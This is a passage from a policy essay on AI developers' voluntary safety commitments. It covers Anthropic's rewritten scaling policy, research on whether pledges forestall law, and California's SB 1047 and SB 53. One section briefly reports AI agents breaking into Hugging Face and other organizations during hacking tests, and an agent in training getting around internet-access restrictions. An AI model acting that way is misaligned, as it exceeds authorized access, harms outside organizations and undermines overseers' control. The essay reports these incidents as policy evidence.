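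The company said that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through a theft by one of a few employees. That argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier standard. Karnofsky later wrote that people had disagreed about what the standard required, and that protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

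### The new wording on pausing

The February 2026 rewrite was a much larger change. The table compares the wording in force just before it, version 2.2, with version 3.0.

| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the general promise? | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | To publish risk reports explaining whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks |
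| What if the required safeguards are not ready? | Use temporary measures that are just as strong, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general duty to withdraw a model |
| When must Anthropic stop training? | When a model in training matches or exceeds one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security is in place | Only for "highly capable" models, in two competitive situations |

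On the last point, the old text read, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

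Anthropic's remaining promises to delay do not cover a close race in which one rival is careless. Yet this is the case that worries the company most, and the one it rewrote its policy to deal with. In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic describes a cautious developer pausing while others carry on without strong safeguards, and says this "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

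Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than it sounded, however. GovAI points out that every version before 2026 had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Careful readers could have seen that the promise depended on rivals, but the clause was in a footnote and most people seem to have missed it.

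The rewrite also left Anthropic's existing ASL-3 safeguards in place. The company had never defined the next level in much detail, but it did give up a promise about future models, including an expectation that it would protect their weights from state-backed thieves. It now lists that kind of security only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic justified changing its policy by citing its ambiguous tests, the political climate and higher requirements that no company could easily meet alone. It could have defined those requirements loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it changed the text before its models reached the higher levels.

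Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, defended it more forcefully. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions on Anthropic's work that would have the same effect. He thought at least some rivals would treat such a pause as an opportunity.

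Karnofsky also argued that the old promise was damaging Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed a higher threshold, it would have to slow down or stop, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not dangerous or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

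The best argument for the rewrite is that a promise can make a company less honest if the company also judges whether the promise applies. But letting someone else make that judgment would also remove the conflict of interest. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make it. They can now admit that a model is dangerous with fewer consequences for the company, but the admission also protects people less.

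GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to maintain a promise it would not fulfil. They also valued the new risk reports, especially because they cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally.

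Their criticisms are still substantial. Anthropic would once have had to abandon a public promise, and face scrutiny for it, if it released a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have been a believable warning to governments because of what the company would have given up. A report in which the company admits to high risk but defends the release would probably attract far less attention. Other developers modeled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding risk reports in return. Williams and Freund also thought that a company worried about a race it cannot stop alone should campaign harder for regulation.

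They suggested promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability. These would burden the company much less than a pause. The suggestion is persuasive because it holds even if Anthropic's account of the race is right. If only the most demanding promises were unrealistic, the company could have replaced them with less demanding ones that were still binding. Instead, it describes its new safety goals as "not hard commitments".

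In a narrow sense, Anthropic did not break its word. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, it followed its own procedure and, by its account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But the promise to pause was meant to matter when safety required sacrifices, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected that moment to come. The commitment was therefore never tested when it would have been hardest to keep. For someone who wanted the policy to hold until there was a law, withdrawing the promise is nearly as bad as breaking it.

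The procedure for changing the policy also shows that this power is far from delegated authority. Anthropic doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree to a change, and it only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

### The later versions

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April it added what it called a clarification, that it remained free to pause in situations the policy does not mention. The policy now says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in those cases. This is a statement of attitude, and an outsider could hardly show that the company had violated it.

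The definition of a "highly capable" model, on which both promises to delay depend, has also changed. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if the pace held steady only because AI tools offset a slowdown elsewhere.

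Suppose that AI tools kept progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have fallen by half. Anthropic would not count this as a doubling, even though the tools would account for half of the progress. The threshold could still be met in another way, if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic reasons that steady progress gives little cause to expect a sudden acceleration, which is the danger the threshold is meant to detect. That may be right, but Anthropic decided alone when it must slow down, and it did so while its models were getting closer to the threshold.

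Anthropic's revisions have tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April it let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, however, it stopped promising to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

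Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work a few months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's models also breached three organizations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

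OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes a much broader halt, covering other training and testing of the company's most capable models wherever they could use tools. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

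These decisions are evidence against the view that companies will never put safety ahead of speed. Shelving a finished model is expensive, but OpenAI did it because of its own tests, before any customer had used the model. The decisions also somewhat weaken the argument that a developer gains nothing by stopping alone, although OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the same summer, so each would have lost less by doing so.

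The pauses are weaker evidence that written commitments work. Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down by a significant amount because of a policy like Anthropic's. The summer pauses were short and partial, and they followed embarrassing incidents. OpenAI's September halt fits his prediction less well because it was broad and had no announced end, but it too followed an incident. Anthropic chose to pause and was not bound to, since its promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing and do not mention a model that breaks into other organizations during a test.

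OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI itself therefore decided what to stop, which safeguards were missing and how confident it needed to be. A more reckless company could have continued training after the same incidents.

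## Do voluntary commitments weaken the demand for law?

Forestalling is voluntary action by firms that makes binding law less likely or reduces the demand for it. Both admirers and critics of self-regulation think it happens. In the conservative magazine City Journal, an advocate of self-regulation by AI companies quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that when an industry regulates itself effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes". For a similar reason, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute is suspicious of OpenAI's calls for regulation. She says they always come with a qualifier, such as covering only models above a threshold that excludes everything the company already sells.

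If voluntary commitments forestalled AI law, that would undermine the stopgap view, because promises meant to hold until there was a law would have helped to prevent one. It would also be evidence that governments would otherwise have acted, which the complaint about companies taking over public decisions still lacks. But a promise could also increase the demand for law by drawing attention to a problem and showing that companies can do something about it. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in studies of environmental rules and the treatment of farm animals.

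### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The best evidence that voluntary commitments forestall law comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The paper reports survey experiments on three groups that can press for environmental law: activists, 1,708 members of the public, and two samples of government officials. The experiments covered six issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Some respondents learned that companies had promised to restrain themselves. The researchers varied how many firms in the industry had joined (half or all) and how much the firms had promised to do.

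The activists had ties to Audubon, an American bird conservation organization. The table shows their support for strict government regulation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the companies had promised | Support for strict regulation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 |
| A lot, with every firm taking part | 49 |
| A little, with every firm taking part | 55 |
| Either amount, with half the firms taking part | 66 to 67 |

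A shallow promise from the whole industry had 70% of the effect of a deep one and cost the companies much less. When only half the firms joined, the activists hardly changed their minds, perhaps because they thought the other half still needed a law.

Malhotra and colleagues found that fairly modest voluntary programs made both voters and officials less keen on strict regulation, with the clearest effects when every company took part. The result for officials may matter most, because a pledge that satisfies the people who draft laws could stop a bill before most voters have heard of the pledge or the bill.

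A survey experiment measures what people say just after reading about a promise. In a real campaign, opponents would point out the promise's weaknesses, and people might forget it or see companies break it. The effects in politics could therefore be much smaller than 20 points.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that announcements of corporate action can instead increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. They ran two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The American Bar Foundation's description of their project, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, gives the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens. Customers might conclude that companies are dealing with the problem and no law is needed, or that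 cages are a real problem, since even McDonald's thinks so, and want a law for everyone. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators use corporate endorsements in their public information efforts.

The two results concern different kinds of law, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the company was already doing. Malhotra and colleagues asked about government rules stricter than the promises. A voluntary practice could well make people more willing to require that practice and less willing to go beyond it. This would fit Karnofsky's complaint in 2026 that regulators find it much easier to require what AI developers already do. But no single experiment has tested both parts of this explanation, and the studies also differ in their issues and participants.

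### Why a government might wait

Voluntary safeguards can forestall regulation even when no one is fooled. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modeled a government and a company that know everything relevant about each other. The company most prefers having no safeguards, and the government likes that outcome least. But both would rather have the company adopt safeguards voluntarily than have the government impose them, because public regulation brings inspections and paperwork.

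If the government is about to regulate, the company should adopt safeguards first, but if the government expects the company to do so soon, it should wait and save the cost of regulating. The company then has no reason to act. Because no fixed plan is stable for both sides, in equilibrium each acts at random times, at a certain rate per year.

Let *r* be the interest rate, *c* the company's yearly cost of adopting safeguards by itself, and *k* its extra cost if the government imposes them. The government gains *s* a year from voluntary safeguards and *s − q* from imposed ones, where *q* is the cost of administration. Regulating immediately is worth (*s − q*)/*r* to the government. If the company acts at rate *φ*, waiting is worth *φs*/[*r*(*r + φ*)]. The government is willing to do either only when these are equal, which gives

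*φ* = *r*(*s − q*)/*q*.

The same reasoning about the company gives the rate at which the government regulates:

*γ* = *rc*/*k*.

Suppose the interest rate is 5%. Safeguards cost the company $10 million a year if it adopts them voluntarily and $20 million if the government imposes them. They are worth $50 million a year to the government, which would pay $10 million to administer a law. Under these assumptions, the company acts at a rate of 20% a year and the government at 5%. It takes four years on average for one of them to act, and there is an 80% chance that the company goes first.

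Now suppose that administering the law costs $25 million. The government becomes more willing to wait, so the company can lower its chance of acting to 5% a year. The average wait rises to ten years, and the chance that the government has to step in rises from 20% to 50%. Making regulation more expensive for the government therefore makes public regulation more likely, but also delays it.

The company gains because it avoids the extra cost of public regulation. The government does no better than if it had regulated on the first day, because its losses from the delay cancel out its savings. Because of the delay, people who want the safeguards lose a sixth of the value of immediate protection in the first example and a third in the second. Egorov and Harstad (2017) generalize the point in the abstract of the published version. If a regulator is ready to act, private campaigning and self-regulation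 help firms and harm activists. Without such a regulator, firms give in only to end or avoid boycotts, and the effects reverse.

The model makes two important assumptions, that the company cannot withdraw safeguards once it has adopted them and that they protect the public as well as a law would. Under these assumptions, a government can sensibly accept the safeguards and stop working on a law. If the company could withdraw them a year later, a well-informed government would have much less reason to stop.

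### Germany's climate bargain of 1995

In Germany the bargain was explicit. In March 1995 industry associations promised special efforts to cut their energy use or carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. Total emissions could still rise if production grew fast enough. In return, Helmut Kohl's government gave voluntary action priority over new regulation. It shelved a planned rule on the use of waste heat and refrained from imposing an energy tax on industry.

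Critics argued that ordinary efficiency improvements would achieve much of the promised cut anyway. Under pressure, the associations strengthened the declaration in 1996 by removing the words "up to", changing the base year to 1990 and accepting monitoring by an economic research institute.

The bargain ended soon after Kohl lost the 1998 election. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens introduced an energy tax in April 1999, but manufacturers at first paid only a fifth of the standard rate. The declaration therefore seems to have delayed the tax, and industry got better terms when it arrived.

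It is hard to say how much of this the declaration caused. Industry already had plenty of influence over Kohl's government, which might never have passed a tax that its business supporters opposed. But the government openly offered to hold back in exchange for the promise, and that is much better evidence that a pledge forestalled law than if the government had simply failed to act after a pledge. The White House announced no comparable exchange in 2023, and Biden called for new laws on the day the companies made their commitments.

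### What carries over to AI

The AI commitments look like the kind of promise that was second most effective on Audubon's activists, behind the deep one. They are broad, with 16 signatories to the White House list and 20 to the Seoul text, and most of them are fairly shallow. But their breadth is less clear than those totals suggest. The White House signatories that Wang and colleagues scored include Adobe and Salesforce but not xAI, which signed only at Seoul, and neither list includes the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Several Seoul signatories have no policy on METR's list. Someone who knew about these gaps might react as the activists did when half the firms stayed out.

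The model applies less well to AI commitments because they are easy to withdraw, as Anthropic showed when it changed its promise to pause. The model also assumes a government that can regulate whenever it chooses, which is a poor description of Congress. No federal law was near in 2023, so the White House commitments had little to forestall, and some safeguards were probably better than none. Voluntary commitments could more plausibly forestall law in Britain, where a government with a parliamentary majority can usually pass the bills it wants. When asked about mandatory commitments in 2024, the British government pointed to the voluntary ones.

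No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about AI companies' commitments changes support for binding law. The nearest study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compares the two kinds of rule but does not test whether one affects demand for the other. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare. Each proposal prioritized safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and operated nationally or internationally.

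People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. Giving authority to governments made a difference of only about 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority, those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. For AI at work, respondents had no clear preference overall.

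People in this survey cared much more about the purpose of the rules than about who was in charge. This supports the concern that voluntary commitments could forestall law, because a company that convinces people its rules put safety first has addressed most of what they care about. However, the study did not cover catastrophic risk, and people may be less willing to trust companies with a danger that large.

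Commitments could reduce support for law by increasing trust in companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that survey respondents who trust an AI company are less likely to support strong regulation, but this link is no longer significant after controlling for how risky people think AI is. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation in an analysis that included perceived risk. Both results are consistent with trust reducing support for regulation by making AI seem less dangerous. If so, people who believe a company's commitment could become less likely to demand law, even if they don't come to prefer self-regulation in principle. But these are correlations, and people may instead trust the companies because they already think AI is safe.

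In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers told some people that a company had safeguards against its AI system suffering and told others that it had none, then asked whether they supported the company's project, not whether they supported a law. In an experiment described in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025), reading news about technology's effect on jobs changed people's views on regulation only modestly on average. This is a reason not to assume that a news story about a pledge would move those views by 20 points.

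Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by describing the Seoul commitments to a random half of a sample, then asking everyone whether they support each of two laws, one that requires what the companies promised and one that goes much further. If the explanation suggested above for the environmental results is correct, the description would raise support for the first law and lower support for the second.

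### Public opinion and attention since 2023

Polls cannot replace that experiment, but they show that demand for law did not collapse after the companies made their promises. In May 2023, two months before the White House announcement, 41% of registered voters in the Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023) wanted Congress to be the driving force behind AI rules, and 20% wanted technology companies to be. The group campaigns against the big technology companies, and its survey described Congress as representing the public interest in the answer the group favored.

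Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), published less than three weeks after the announcement, reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that voters supported a federal agency for AI by 56% to 14%. In 2024 YouGov repeated questions it had asked a year earlier about regulating 40 industries, which makes its comparison more useful than most. It found that support for more regulation of AI had risen.

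By June 2026 the preference for public rules was strong. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, also supplied the 2023 poll to Axios. These gaps are much wider than the 3 points that Lundgren and Tallberg found, probably in part because the institute asked directly who should lead. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose between whole proposals, which could also differ in their aims and in whether they worked nationally or internationally.

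In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a poll of 1,690 adults the same month, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, 16% wanted the company to have it, and 35% said they were not sure, which the poll allowed as an answer. Eighty percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system that it found to pose a risk. Only 9% thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies.

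Americans do not always prefer government when pollsters ask who should be responsible. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* found, in a 2024 study of eight countries including the United States, that most people wanted online platforms rather than governments to be responsible for the platforms' content policies. The comparison isn't exact, since government control of speech raises fears that a rule on biological weapons does not. Still, the finding makes it less likely that respondents in the AI polls chose government out of habit.

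These polls rule out the claim that voluntary commitments satisfied the American public. The commitments could still have had a smaller effect, because demand for law might have risen even faster without them. Support for a strict measure can fall when people are offered a milder one. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning local data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers, dropped from 57% to 38% when pollsters offered standards as an alternative. But choosing between two policies is different from learning that companies are already doing something.

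Attention to AI has also grown, so the commitments fail the salience test for depoliticization, which requires attention to fall. The National Conference of State Legislatures found AI bills in at least 25 American states in 2023, at least 45 in 2024 and all 50 in 2025. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, while 21% supported them. Concern was bipartisan, and the center described the public as waiting to see what politicians would do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that elected officials from the president to township supervisors had to deal with public opinion on AI.

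The companies had other ways to resist regulation. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, describe a 2025 proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which many people saw as a win for AI firms. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If promises had been enough to end the demand for law, the industry would hardly have needed the moratorium. Because companies were making promises and lobbying at the same time, it is also difficult to tell which of the two caused a bill to fail.

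Attention to AI is growing, but hardly anyone outside a small group of specialists argues about how much biological help a model may give, or who should set the limit. Many of the state bills concerned deepfakes or the government's own use of AI, and opposition to data centers is often about electricity bills and water. Voters do support rules on catastrophic risk when pollsters ask. They preferred mandatory measures against dangers such as AI-made bioweapons to leaving responsibility with users, by 78% to 8%, according to the AI Policy Institute.

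## Did the commitments lead to the laws?

The American laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI all came after the White House commitments of July 2023. This timing proves little about whether the commitments led to the laws, because legislatures might have acted anyway. A stronger claim is that lawmakers copied what companies had promised. The strongest claim is that the laws would not have passed without the promises, and the stopgap view depends on something close to this.

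There is good evidence, mostly from California, that lawmakers copied from the voluntary commitments, but much weaker evidence that they needed the commitments in order to act.

### The executive order of October 2023

On October 30, 2023, three months after the first companies made their commitments, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Using the Defense Production Act of 1950, it required developers to tell the federal government about any model they were training with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to report the results of their red-team tests. The companies had already promised to run such tests and to share information about dangers with governments, so the order made parts of two promises compulsory.

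The executive order is weak evidence that the commitments led to regulation. On the day Biden announced the commitments, he also said that executive action was coming, so one group of officials was already planning both. The companies' agreement may have made the order less controversial, but the government was already willing to regulate.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. The order's threshold for a large model, 10²⁶ operations, later appeared in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which became law. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech noted that SB 1047 drew on concepts from the order. Neither the White House list nor the Seoul text has a threshold for computing power, so a central definition in California's law came from the government rather than the companies.

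### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of a frontier AI safety bill in September 2023, days before Anthropic released its first policy. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. He could therefore have borrowed from the White House list and the earliest company policies for the first draft, but not from the Seoul text.

The bill would have made a developer write a safety and security protocol before training a model that cost more than $100 million. According to a June 2024 California State Assembly analysis, the protocol had to identify tests and describe when the developer would shut a model down and how the developer could change the protocol. Anthropic's policy already had tests, conditions for a pause and a procedure for amendments. The analysis said the required risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these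 developers already claim to implement".

Senator Scott Wiener made the same argument when the bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from his office, he called the bill a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

This was a fair description of the bill's testing requirements but not of the whole bill. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The Seoul promise not to release a dangerous model let each company decide which models were too dangerous. Under the bill, the state attorney general could have gone to court if a model caused harm or threatened public safety. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train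 the model, and 30% for a repeat offense. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also lists an annual outside audit, which neither the White House list nor the Seoul text required.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. It mainly argued that the federal government should handle the national security and competitiveness questions that frontier models raise. It also cited the White House commitments among existing federal efforts, and said they provided "a valuable framework to standardize and formalize safety efforts". (At one point OpenAI treated the commitments as part of the October executive order, which no company signed.) The letter is direct evidence that a developer used its voluntary commitments to argue against a binding law, although only as a supporting argument. Wiener replied that the bill would have companies do what they had already committed to doing (PYMNTS,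 *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*).

Other developers were divided. Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom and called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

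Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention the voluntary commitments. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law with a better empirical basis. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He mentioned guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and risk studies by his own agencies, which was the closest he came to suggesting that other efforts could replace the bill.

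The veto message for SB 1047 does not support the view that the commitments led to the veto, although the bill was the best candidate for a case in which they stopped a government that was about to act. They may still have played a part, since governors do not write down all their reasons and OpenAI's letter shows that the argument was being made. But the lobbying and the letter from Congress explain the veto at least as well.

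Senator Scott Wiener changed his emphasis after the veto. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the companies' commitments admirable but said that such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A month earlier, he had cited the commitments to show that his bill asked for little, but now he cited their weakness to show that California still needed a law. The two arguments are compatible, and he needed both, because the bill would have been less necessary if companies reliably kept their promises.

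### The European code of practice

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments. That version contained little about general-purpose models, but in June 2023, a month before the White House announcement, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the companies that make them. Europe was therefore going to have a law whatever American companies promised.

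Company policies probably had more influence on how the law works in practice. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework, define levels of risk, and go ahead with a model only if the signatory judges the risk acceptable. These requirements closely resemble the Seoul text and the policies that frontier developers had been writing since 2023, which are the most likely model for the chapter.

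OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although it had signed the commitments at Seoul. The code also covers copyright and transparency, so Meta's refusal may have had little to do with safety. Still, a company that makes a voluntary promise may not accept a similar one that a regulator will check.

### What SB 53 copied and what it left out

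After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a policy for frontier models, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. The California State Assembly's analysis lists SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the expert group's June 2025 report as inspirations for the bill. It does not list the voluntary commitments, but they do appear in the law.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as a best practice. In the same finding, the legislature says that some developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient, so California must make it mandatory. The legislature therefore cited both the voluntary practice and its uneven results as reasons for the law.

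*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, says that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on testing and safety protocols, and that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* also describes the law as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into public accountability.

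The table pairs parts of the law with the promises they resemble. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and comply with a framework that covers the subjects in the first, second and last rows.

| Voluntary promise | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable (Seoul) | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
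| Protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders (White House) | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights against external and internal parties |
| Report what each significant new model can do and where it fails (White House) | Publish a report on each new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Explain changes of approach publicly (Seoul) | Publish a material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification |
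| Do not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risk below the threshold (Seoul) | Describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy |

The first four rows are close matches. A company can meet the reporting requirement with the system card or model card it already publishes. But the last row shows that SB 53 left out the most demanding promise in the Seoul text. The law requires a company to explain how it decides whether to release a model, but does not specify when it must not release one. Wiener's office described both of his bills as codifying the commitments, and the bill that would have banned dangerous releases failed.

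Legislators also removed a good deal from SB 53 to reduce opposition. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The final version requires no audits and caps fines at $1 million per violation. It also drops provisions that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers and made companies publish their assessments of models they use only internally. Several kinds of incident are now reportable only if they cause actual harm. Mission Local reports that in 2026 the state said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

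Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The plainest difference between the two bills is that SB 53 requires much less of companies. It may also have mattered that the expert group had since given him the evidence he asked for. His objection that SB 1047 singled out the largest models does not explain the change well, because SB 53 depends on size at least as much. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue.

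### What the companies asked for in 2025

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Assembly's list of registered supporters of SB 53. Its letter described the requirements as ones that would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and warned that, without a law, competition could give companies growing reasons to cut back their safety programs. This support is the best evidence that voluntary practice made a law easier to pass, because a company that already published a policy had little to lose and wanted the same duty to apply to its rivals.

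Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf on August 11, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it signed the EU code or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to federal testing of its models.

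The first half of this proposal is reasonable enough, because European regulators can check whether a signatory follows the code. The second half would have let a voluntary agreement replace a state law. For example, a company could have agreed to let federal experts test whether its models help people make biological weapons. It would then not have had to publish the framework that California requires, even if the agreement did not mention one.

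The final law contains a much narrower provision. California may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, but only if they are at least equivalent. A company that chooses to follow the federal rules and then breaks them violates California law.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, still opposed the narrowed bill unless legislators amended it further. They argued that it overlooked small developers with powerful models, such as DeepSeek, that it endangered trade secrets and that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error. In the passages the committee quoted, they did not claim that voluntary commitments made the law unnecessary. That argument had become harder to make by then, because the bill mostly required what leading companies said they were doing.

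### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 cleared the California legislature. Like SB 53, it required developers to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it was stricter in some respects. According to the Assembly analysis of SB 53, the New York bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

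The version the legislature passed also had a counterpart to the Seoul promise not to release a model in the extreme case. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that this version required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The word "unreasonable" lets someone outside the company disagree with its judgment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

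Illinois, by contrast, requires the annual independent audits that California had dropped from SB 53. The governor signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its closest voluntary forerunner is the yearly review of procedures in Anthropic's policy, since the Seoul text only called for companies to consider outside evaluations. SB 315 covers all major frontier developers, including those that had never offered such checks, which shows that a state legislature can require more than most companies have promised.

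### Congress, Britain and federal preemption

Congress has still not passed a law that sets safety duties for frontier developers, even though most of the companies that signed the White House commitments are American and President Biden had asked for legislation. If voluntary commitments reliably led to laws, Congress should have been among the first to pass one.

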